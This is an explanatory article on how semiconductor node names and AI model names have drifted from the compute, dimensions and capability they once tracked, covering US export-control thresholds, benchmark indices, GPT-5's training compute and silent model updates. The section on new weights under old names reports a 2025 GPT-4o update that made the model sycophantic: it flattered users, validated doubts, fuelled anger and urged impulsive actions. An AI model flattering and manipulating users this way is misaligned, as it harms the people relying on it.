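Another US regulation combines a node name with an old physical meaning, and the two can conflict. eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor* counts a logic chip as "legacy" if it is of the "28-nanometer generation or older", which it explains as a gate length of at least 28 nm for a planar transistor. Intel's "45 nm" process is older than that generation, but its gates are only 25 nm long, so it would qualify by age but not by gate length.

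### Memory: from a half-pitch to an area

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security defined advanced DRAM by a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. The half-pitch is a real dimension, but manufacturers can increase memory density substantially while keeping it above that limit. In December 2024 the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) identified two ways to do so. Engineers can arrange the parts of each memory cell more compactly, or they can stack layers of DRAM.

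Stacking was the greater concern because AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips placed beside the processor. Without fast memory, a processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The old definition did not cover HBM.

The December rule therefore replaced the half-pitch with two tests. A DRAM chip counted as advanced if each memory cell covered less than 0.0019 square micrometres or if the chip stored more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. Note 2 to the definition explained how to measure both. Cell area is the wordline dimension multiplied by the bitline dimension (wordlines and bitlines are the crossing wires that select a cell and read it). Memory density is the capacity of a package or stack divided by its footprint, so adding layers raises the density. If a stack sits inside a package, the package's area is used.

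The note also mistakenly described capacity in gigabytes, although the limit was in gigabits, and a gigabyte is eight gigabits. A chip exactly at the limit of 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre stores 0.036 gigabytes per square millimetre. An exporter who followed the note literally and compared 0.036 with 0.288 would have thought the chip was far below the limit. The bureau corrected the unit in January 2025.

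The bureau changed the limits at the same time. The December figures came from the IEEE roadmap's description of an "18 nm half-pitch" memory cell, which has an area of 0.00194 square micrometres, equal to six squares 18 nm on a side. The bureau found that, in real production, chips the industry regarded as equivalent to "18 nm" had larger cells than the roadmap's theoretical model.

| Test for advanced DRAM | October 2022 | December 2024 | January 2025 |
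|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch | 18 nm or less | dropped | dropped |
| Cell area, in square micrometres | none | below 0.0019 | below 0.0026 |
| Gigabits per square millimetre | none | above 0.288 | above 0.20 |
| Vertical connections through each chip | none | none | more than 3,000 |

The January limits extended the controls to factories that the December definition had missed. The bureau also added a test of through-silicon vias, the vertical connections through which the chips in an HBM stack communicate, to catch any remaining DRAM of the kind it was concerned about.

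These two tests may also explain the conflicting memory figures for LMC. At 0.0026 square micrometres per cell, a square millimetre holds 385 million cells, almost exactly the 383 million in the group's paper. A density of 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre is 200 million cells, the figure in Moore's feature. The paper's figure probably counts cells within the memory array, while the feature's is an average over a whole chip, including the circuits around the array, so both could be correct for similar memory. The export rule avoids the confusion by setting a separate limit for each quantity and specifying the area to use. Anyone who sets a threshold has to do the same, because honest measurements can differ by a factor of two when the procedure isn't specified.

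### AI chips and the limits they were designed around

Officials also wanted to restrict finished AI chips according to how much computing they can do. The January 2025 rule uses total processing performance (TPP), which is based on the multiply-accumulate, the operation D = A × B + C that makes up most of the work in training and running a model. By convention, each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. To calculate TPP, engineers multiply the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the inputs, then add up the results for all the processing units on the chip.

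Including the number of bits prevents a manufacturer from changing the result just by quoting operations on shorter numbers, which are easier to perform. In the rule's example, 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers give a TPP of 4,800, as do 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed for calculations in which the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. The rule counts only "dense" calculations, which excludes the higher figure. Otherwise, the chip's TPP could also have been calculated as 9,984.

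The original rule of October 2022 also used a limit of 4,800, but it restricted only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This speed matters because a large training run is spread over many chips. The A100 ran at exactly 600. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. This change was legal and took the chip outside the rule.

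A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed connection speed from the definition after learning that additional chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Some companies had complained that only a small group of experts could understand the 2022 rules. The bureau disputed this in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) but simplified the calculations for AI chips.

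Removing one condition would still have let a manufacturer split a powerful chip into several smaller ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, for the customer to connect. The revised rule therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres, counting only logic made with non-planar transistors. The limits below are as published in January 2025. The US government has since changed its licensing policy for AI chips.

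| TPP | Performance density | Level of control |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | higher |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | higher |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | lower |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | lower |

Chips below 4,800 that nobody designed or marketed for data centres are exempt, which keeps most gaming hardware out of the rule.

The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. Cutting it into three equal parts would give each part a TPP of 1,664 but leave the performance density unchanged, because performance and area would both fall by two thirds. Each part would still face the higher level of control. Cutting it into four would reduce each part's TPP to 1,248, low enough to escape the rule, but the customer would then have to connect four times as many chips.

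Performance density makes the limits more expensive to avoid, but not impossible. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 can avoid both levels if its performance density is below 3.2. This requires a logic area of at least 750 square millimetres, close to the largest chip that factories can print in one piece. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China after the 2023 rule, is an example. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, about 1% below the limit. Its chip measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9.

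Nvidia gave up a great deal of computing performance to meet the limits, but the H20 kept very fast memory, which TPP does not count and which is important when a model is generating text. Regulators should expect companies to respond to any published threshold in the same way, by reducing the regulated quantity to just below it and keeping or improving whatever the rule leaves out.

The bureau applied the same reasoning when it restricted HBM sold separately. It limited memory bandwidth per square millimetre to 2 gigabytes per second, which every HBM stack in production exceeded. Buyers could have got around a limit on total bandwidth by using more stacks of a smaller size, at little extra cost.

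### What a foundry can check

A practical weakness of TPP is that the company making a chip may not know its TPP. A foundry knows which process it used, but working out a chip's performance from the customer's design file is difficult, and the contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the file. The bureau was concerned that some customers, including shell companies acting for restricted Chinese firms, would give the foundry a false figure.

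In 2023 the bureau told foundries to treat a product as suspicious if it contained HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It later determined that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. For example, a customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry wants to export a logic chip made at the "16/14 nanometer" node or below, or with non-planar transistors, the rule presumes that it is a restricted AI chip for data centres. The foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways:

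- A designer that the US government trusts states the chip's TPP and performance density, and they are below the limits. The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm, and other designers in certain countries could qualify by agreeing to regular reporting.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and certain other countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
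- An approved packaging company confirms the same thing.

For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The rule gives no separate figure for 2028. The increases account for the growing number of transistors in ordinary chips as manufacturing improves.

The bureau chose these criteria because the companies that make the chip can check them. It described the node as "immediately verifiable by the foundry", and a foundry and a packaging company can together establish the transistor count. Neither criterion measures AI performance as directly as TPP, since a large phone processor might exceed 30 billion transistors without being useful for training models. But a less direct measure that an independent party can check may work better than a precise one that only the customer knows. The node name is acceptable here because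 the foundry knows which process it ran and the 2016 chart determines which processes count.

The transistor count covers all the advanced logic in the finished package, so splitting a product into several small chips does not lower it. To estimate the count for one chip, the foundry can multiply the transistor density of the process by the chip's area. The result is usually too high because real designs pack transistors less densely than the process allows. An A100 has about 54 billion transistors, but multiplying its area by the 108 million per square millimetre of TSMC's "7 nm" process gives 89 billion. An overestimate is safe when it is below 30 billion, since the true count must be lower.

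The rule defines the density of a process as the number of transistors that a manufacturer "can" fit into a square millimetre, but gives no formula. TSMC's "5 nm" process has a density of 138 million transistors per square millimetre by Bohr's method, so a chip could be up to 217 square millimetres under the 30-billion-transistor limit. At the SRAM array's density of 286 million, the maximum would be 105 square millimetres. For borderline cases, the foundry may instead use design software to estimate the number of transistors from the customer's file, if its contract lets it open the file.

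## How AI model names separated from compute and capability

### When the number followed the compute

The numbers in OpenAI's GPT series once tracked a physical quantity about as well as early node names did. OpenAI trained each whole-number model with roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). (Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on AI models and the hardware behind them.) Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* extends the trend to GPT-5 and arrives at 10^27 FLOP, enough to repeat the whole training of GPT-2 a million times. Working backwards from that figure gives a rough size for each run:

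| Model | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the previous whole-number model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10^21 | – |
| GPT-3 | 10^23 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 10^25 | 100 |
| GPT-5, had it followed the trend | 10^27 | 100 |

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, still fitted the pattern. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow puts its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. If a whole version number represents a 100-fold increase in compute, half a number should represent a 10-fold increase, because 10 is the square root of 100.

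tmychow also checked whether the extra compute had paid off. Meta had released eight Llama 3 models of very different sizes within eight months, too short a time for training methods to improve much, so the differences between them mostly reflect compute. The relationship between compute and benchmark scores in those eight models predicts how much GPT-4.5 should improve on GPT-4. GPT-4.5 met the prediction or slightly beat it.

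Capability rose less evenly than compute, even in the early years. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, also from Epoch AI, uses an older edition of the data and gives 105 for InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions), 119 for GPT-3.5 and 126 for GPT-4. The score rose 14 points from InstructGPT to GPT-3.5, but only 7 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The sizes of these gains are very uncertain because the margins of error are wide, from 80 to 112 for InstructGPT.

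### Names out of order

In September 2024, OpenAI started a second series of models, numbered again from 1, with o1-preview. The o-series consisted of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI ran the two series side by side for most of a year, and their numbers were not comparable.

The ECI values from here on come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 unless another source is cited. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, five points less than o1, although it came out two months later and had a higher number in its name. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini together on 16 April 2025, and o4-mini scored slightly lower. GPT-4o and o4-mini, whose names are easy to confuse, scored 17 points apart.

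OpenAI released GPT-4.1 two days before o3 and more than six weeks after GPT-4.5, although version numbers within one maker's main line usually rise over time. The two GPT models scored almost the same (137.5 and 137.6), so the lower number did not mean a weaker model.

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024 and a different model under the same name on 22 October. The second model scored 4.3 points higher than the first. By comparison, GPT-4o, released 14 months after the original GPT-4, scored 2.6 points higher than it. Many users called the October model "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" to tell the two apart, and Anthropic numbered its next Sonnet 3.7.

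Names became harder to follow in 2026, when the large developers combined version numbers with named tiers. In July, Sol was the most expensive tier of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient one for everyday work. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that the new Sol costs $10 per million output tokens and the new Astra $40. Someone who learned in July that Sol was the strongest tier and chose it again in November would have picked the second strongest.

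The tiers also don't advance together. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) lists a GPT-6.1 Sol and a GPT-6.1 Terra, but Astra went straight from 6 to 6.2. Keverenge also reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops and confusing answers. OpenAI thought some of them had missed last-minute improvements. If so, those testers reviewed a slightly different model from the one on sale.

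Even a full name without a tier can cover a wide range. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, and GPT-5.5 Instant, released 12 days later, scored 143.6.

Anthropic's Fable line started at version 5 in June 2026, and Sonnet and Opus reached 5 in the following weeks. Claude Sonnet 5 scored about two points lower than Claude Opus 4.8, which was a month older. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

Google's cheaper Flash line reached higher version numbers than its Pro line. Gemini 3.7 Flash was on sale in August 2026, when Google had not yet shipped Gemini 3.5 Pro. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 157.1, above the 154.6 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini 3.6 Flash had scored slightly lower than 3.5 Flash. For Gemini 4, Google used the names of chemical elements, such as Argon.

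Meta had reached Llama 4 in 2025, but it restarted its numbering with Muse Spark in April 2026. Muse Spark 1.1, released that July, scored 21 points above Llama 4 Maverick despite its lower version number. The Chinese developer DeepSeek sometimes adds a date instead of changing the version number. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, released on 13 August, scored six points more than April's V4 Pro. The date doesn't indicate the size of the improvement, but readers won't mistake it for a measure of it.

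### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which had never happened between a GPT model and its immediate predecessor. The exact amounts are uncertain.

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September of that year, researchers found ways to scale up the post-training behind reasoning models. Tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and a developer could cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a developer could get the same performance from $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI describes these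 figures as rough, and the saving varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. In this kind of training a model has to attempt huge numbers of tasks, which takes longer and costs more when the model is large. OpenAI would also have needed more good training data than it had. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had seen this as "a big disaster".

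Many people expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 began as an attempt to build it. If that attempt had gone better, "GPT-5" would probably refer to a model that used more compute and came out six months earlier.

Sam Altman put more weight on the cost of running the model. thezvi's *GPT-5* quotes him describing a shortage of processors and saying that OpenAI could have made "another giant model" but would then have disappointed the many people who wanted to use it. Epoch AI is less sure that this mattered much, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to produce a smaller, cheaper one. The two explanations are compatible, since a smaller model was quicker to finish and cheaper to run.

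The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. It is also unclear how to count a large model that writes training material for a smaller one.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to go back to larger training runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which fits the forecast but does not specify how much compute was used.

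### August 2025

Many people treated GPT-5 as a test of whether AI was still advancing, and concluded that the model had failed it. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* cites New Scientist, which reported that GPT-5's "modest gains" suggested a slowdown, and the Financial Times, which asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". *Notes and updates on GPT-5* says that some people pushed back their forecasts for when advanced AI would arrive, and a few talked about pretraining no longer being a source of progress. Its author had expected GPT-5 to feel like as big a jump as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and described this expectation as naive.

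The launch went badly. OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning, and its request routing was faulty. The name GPT-5 covered a fast model, a reasoning model and a more expensive Pro version. thezvi thought many people had judged the fast model when they should have judged the reasoning model.

People in Washington soon cited GPT-5's supposed failure in arguments about policy. Two days after the release, David Sacks, the Trump administration's lead official on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was overhyped. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, was surprised by how many people in Washington who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure. Analysts told the Financial Times that Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to spreading American chips and models around the world.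 The newspaper also quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, but left out his warning that the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly" until he objected.

Obsolete links this mood to the decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, which it places shortly after Sacks's post. The sequence is weak evidence that GPT-5 changed anyone's mind. thezvi, who also rejected the idea of a slowdown, pointed out that Sacks had been making the same case since he joined the administration, which had already been pursuing market share for months. The more convincing explanation is that GPT-5 gave officials a new argument for a policy they already favoured.

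#### Epoch's comparison of the two steps

The claim of a slowdown depended on the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 being much smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI measured how many percentage points GPT-4 gained over GPT-3, and GPT-5 over GPT-4, on prominent benchmarks. It used a different set of benchmarks for each step, choosing tests that were often cited at the time and looking especially for ones on which the earlier model had struggled. Both steps showed dramatic gains.

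A single set of benchmarks would not have worked, because the old ones left too little room for improvement. Alex Wilkins, who wrote the New Scientist article, gave Obsolete two examples of GPT-5's smaller gain. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-5 scored a few points more. On HumanEval, a coding test, the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%. GPT-4 gained 42 points on MMLU and 67 on HumanEval. No later model could have matched those gains, because only 14 points remained on MMLU and 33 on HumanEval.

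Obsolete also reports results on two benchmarks where models still had room to improve. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real programming problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3% and GPT-5 Pro nearly 97%.

Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose its benchmarks subjectively and that percentage points are an uneven unit, since going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%. It had no scores for the original GPT-4 on three of the benchmarks, so it used scores from later versions, which probably understates the second step. A test on which the earlier model did badly also always leaves room for a large gain. The method can show that both steps were large, but it is poorly suited to showing which was larger.

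Time horizons allow a more direct comparison. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates time horizons of about nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Epoch AI calculates the increases as 36-fold and 25-fold. The second increase was smaller but slightly faster, with the time horizon doubling every 6.2 months over 29 months, compared with every 6.6 months over 34 months for the first.

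#### Where the gain had gone

People who used GPT-5 in August 2025 mostly compared it with the best models of that summer, and OpenAI had already released much of the improvement under other names. The size of the step depends on the starting point:

| Starting point | Release | ECI | Gain to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o, third version | November 2024 | 129.4 | 20.6 |
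| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 12.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.9 |

By April, o3's score was 88% of the way from GPT-4's to GPT-5's. GPT-5 added the remaining gain of about three points in August, which is normal for four months.

GPT-4 had been compared with an older model. Its public predecessor, GPT-3.5, was already about a year old when ChatGPT made it famous. No other model beat GPT-4 on the ECI for roughly a year after its release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted little more than three months. When the best model is never more than a few months old, almost any release will look like a small step.

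Obsolete argued that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to o3, and a commentator quoted by thezvi said it should have. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would then have been 21 points, and the August 2025 model would have been a routine update that added three. The headlines would probably have been different, even though the models and dates were the same.

Epoch AI's later data also count against a slowdown. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the scores of record-setting models from before reasoning models took the lead, and another to the scores of record-setting reasoning models. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. GPT-5 scored 150, almost exactly the second line's value of 150.07 on the day OpenAI released it.

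#### The case for a real slowdown

Some people based their disappointment on better evidence than the name. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, followed testers with good records in their own fields and found that most considered the model an incremental improvement. Daniel Litt, a mathematician, saw no noticeable advance in mathematical work. Jesse Richardson, a leading election forecaster, did not find it good at forecasting elections.

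Benchmark gains might also fail to carry over to real work. Obsolete rejects the talk of stagnation, but it mentions a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down, though they believed they were faster. In another, code that passed automated tests still needed a lot of work before it was usable. If that was typical, neither Epoch AI's comparison nor the ECI would settle the matter, because both rely on benchmarks.

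Obsolete also concedes that an equal advance in measured capability might change less in practice for later models, because they had fewer basic abilities left to acquire. GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, and the models that could do so opened up AI to the general public.

The critic Gary Marcus called GPT-5 a "central icon of the entire scaling approach" and thought its weakness discredited that approach. GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling if OpenAI had trained it with less compute than its predecessor. But Epoch AI found that most leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Post-training, which had grown perhaps tenfold every four months, had made up the difference, and Epoch AI did not expect that pace to last much more than a year. In August 2025 it was reasonable to predict that progress would slow once post-training had caught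 up.

Progress did not fade. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November 2026. That is 24 points above GPT-5, which was released 15 months earlier, whereas the 24-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 29 months. (Epoch AI changed how it calculates scores shortly before, but this moved them by only about one point on average.) The doubt about real work is harder to answer with an index made of benchmark scores.

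### Gain per release

If a new whole number marked a larger advance, scores should rise more with whole-number releases than with decimal ones. The table covers OpenAI's main GPT models from GPT-4.5 on and Anthropic's Opus models from Opus 4 on, excluding the Pro, Codex and small versions. Each gain is relative to the row above.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Gain | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
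| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | 137.63 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 137.54 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| **GPT-5** | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 149.63 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 153.31 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 156.49 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 158.67 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 161.06 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 3 Sep 2026 | 166 | about 4 | about 2.2 |
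| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 143.02 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 144.44 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 149.97 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 154.98 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 155.93 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.73 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 24 Jul 2026 | 161.59 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

The score for GPT-6 Astra comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The gain from Sol to Astra is therefore about four.

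Whole-number steps did not reliably bring larger gains than decimal steps. Opus 5 improved less on its predecessor than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had on theirs, and GPT-6 Astra gained hardly more than GPT-5.2. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra both beat the average decimal step in their series, which was 2.9 points for Opus 4 and 2.2 for GPT-5. But they beat it by only one or two points, and most of these scores have a margin of error of two or three points, so the two cases are weak evidence that whole-number steps bring larger gains. GPT-5 has by far the largest gain in the table only because the table leaves out the o-series. Measured from o3, its gain would be an ordinary 2.9 points.

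One of the biggest capability gains of 2026 came with a version number increase of only 0.1, from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2. Lee scores Fable 5.1 at 164, ten points below Fable 5.2. Epoch AI has since revised some scores, including GPT-6 Astra's from 166 to 169, so the true gain may be smaller. But Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%. That places Fable 5.1 below 169 and makes the gain more than five points.

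Users' impressions do not match the version numbers any more closely. According to *Anthropic ships Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy considered Fable 5, a whole-number release, about as big a step as Claude 4.5, a decimal release.

The choice of index also affects how large an upgrade appears. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "a new generation of intelligence", yet its own announcement lists a score of 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some individual measures changed far more. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can find its way in unfamiliar environments, the score rose from 7.8% to 99.9%, although OpenAI changed two settings for Astra's run. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra's hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. The score on LifeSciBench, a science benchmark, barely moved, from 59.9% to 60.3%.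 A single version number could not show that Astra was a new generation for some purposes and a minor update for others.

The two kinds of step can look alike on a single benchmark. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 5.7 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Rojas reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then added 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost.

### Forecasts tied to a name

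Forecasters who tied a prediction to "GPT-5" assumed they knew what kind of model would get that name. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* predicted that, unless GPT-5 could do research, growth in training runs would then fall back towards historical rates and most gains would come from better software rather than more spending. This was partly right, since better training methods did come to matter more than size. But that change began around September 2024, almost a year before GPT-5, and GPT-5 was a result of it. The forecast treated GPT-5 as the last of the big training runs, but OpenAI made it with a smaller one.

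Yes-or-no questions would have had a similar problem. Suppose a forecasting site had asked in early 2024 whether OpenAI would train GPT-5 with more than ten times GPT-4's compute. A forecaster who correctly foresaw a tenfold larger run, followed by a turn to post-training, would still have had to guess which of the two resulting models OpenAI would call GPT-5. A question about GPT-5's release date would have had the same flaw, because OpenAI could have settled it in February 2025 by releasing GPT-4.5 as GPT-5, the name it had probably intended for that model.

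A forecast tied to a date and a measure avoids this problem. Epoch AI's trend line, which uses data from before GPT-6 Astra's release, gives a 90% range for the score of the next record-setting model on any given day, regardless of the model's name. For 3 September 2026 the range was 162 to 171, and GPT-6 Astra first scored 166. For 9 November the range was about 164 to 174, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of it, although its name changed by only a decimal step.

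## What can change while the model name stays the same

Customers can see when a version number changes, such as from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, but developers and hosting companies also make changes without renaming the model. They can use the same name for different weights, send some requests to another model, change the settings, add or remove a filter, or compress the model so that it costs less to run.

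### New weights under an old name

In June 2023 OpenAI released a second snapshot of GPT-4, and two weeks later it moved the plain name "gpt-4" from the March snapshot to the new one.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the two snapshots in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They asked each whether 500 numbers were prime. The March snapshot answered 97.6% correctly, and the June snapshot 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took the study as evidence that GPT-4 was getting worse.

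Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argued that the study mostly showed a change in how the model tended to respond. All 500 numbers in the test of identifying primes were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor also tried composite numbers, the March snapshot labeled nearly every number prime and the June snapshot labeled nearly every number composite, so the choice of numbers had determined which snapshot looked better. In the programming test, the June snapshot had put formatting marks around its code, which chat software uses to display code. The marks stopped the code from running, and the study counted those answers as failures without checking the code itself. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and still found a drop in accuracy, from 84% to 51%, so the criticism weakened the result but did not eliminate it.

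Programmers could avoid the switch by requesting the March snapshot by its date, but people using the ChatGPT app usually can't choose a snapshot. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch, each with new post-training and all under the same name.

An update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI thought several changes had combined to cause this, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Results from automated tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt something was slightly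 off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

Two days later, on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone testing "GPT-4o" that week could have got the old weights, the new weights, or the new weights with a different system prompt, depending on the day.

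### Several models behind one name

In ChatGPT, a router sent each GPT-5 request to either a fast model or a reasoning model, based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it required, and phrases such as "think hard about this". Smaller versions of these models handled requests after users reached their usage limits.

Faulty routing at launch made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", in Altman's words, and OpenAI did not need to change any weights to fix it. Programmers using the API, which lets other software send requests to the model, could select the reasoning model directly. A benchmark score obtained that way was for a model that some ChatGPT users rarely got.

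### Effort settings and test software

Reasoning effort can affect a score more than a new version does. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings in September 2026, and its Intelligence Index score ranged from 58 at the lowest setting to 66 at the highest, where it produced 11 times as many tokens. Its predecessor, Fable 5, scored 62 at maximum effort. A customer who switched from Fable 5 at maximum effort to Fable 5.1 at low effort to save money could have got a lower-scoring model. Raising Fable 5.1 from the second-highest setting to the highest added one point and increased the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

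The range is wider for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis gives it 43 at low effort, for $1.42 per task, and 57 at maximum effort, for $6.24. (OpenAI quoted 61.2 at the launch. The later figure is probably lower because the index has changed since.)

The software around the model matters too, including the harness, which is the program that passes a task to the model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The "provider adapter" also preserves hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for the model.

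| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the provider adapter, effort hardly affected the score. In the standard harness, the model did worse at low effort than with no reasoning at all, while maximum effort scored highest and cost the least. More effort usually costs more, but here the model may have understood the games sooner and needed fewer moves to finish them.

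ARC Prize considers both harnesses legitimate. The standard one tests every company's model under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. The 99.9% in OpenAI's announcement is the adapter result at high effort.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

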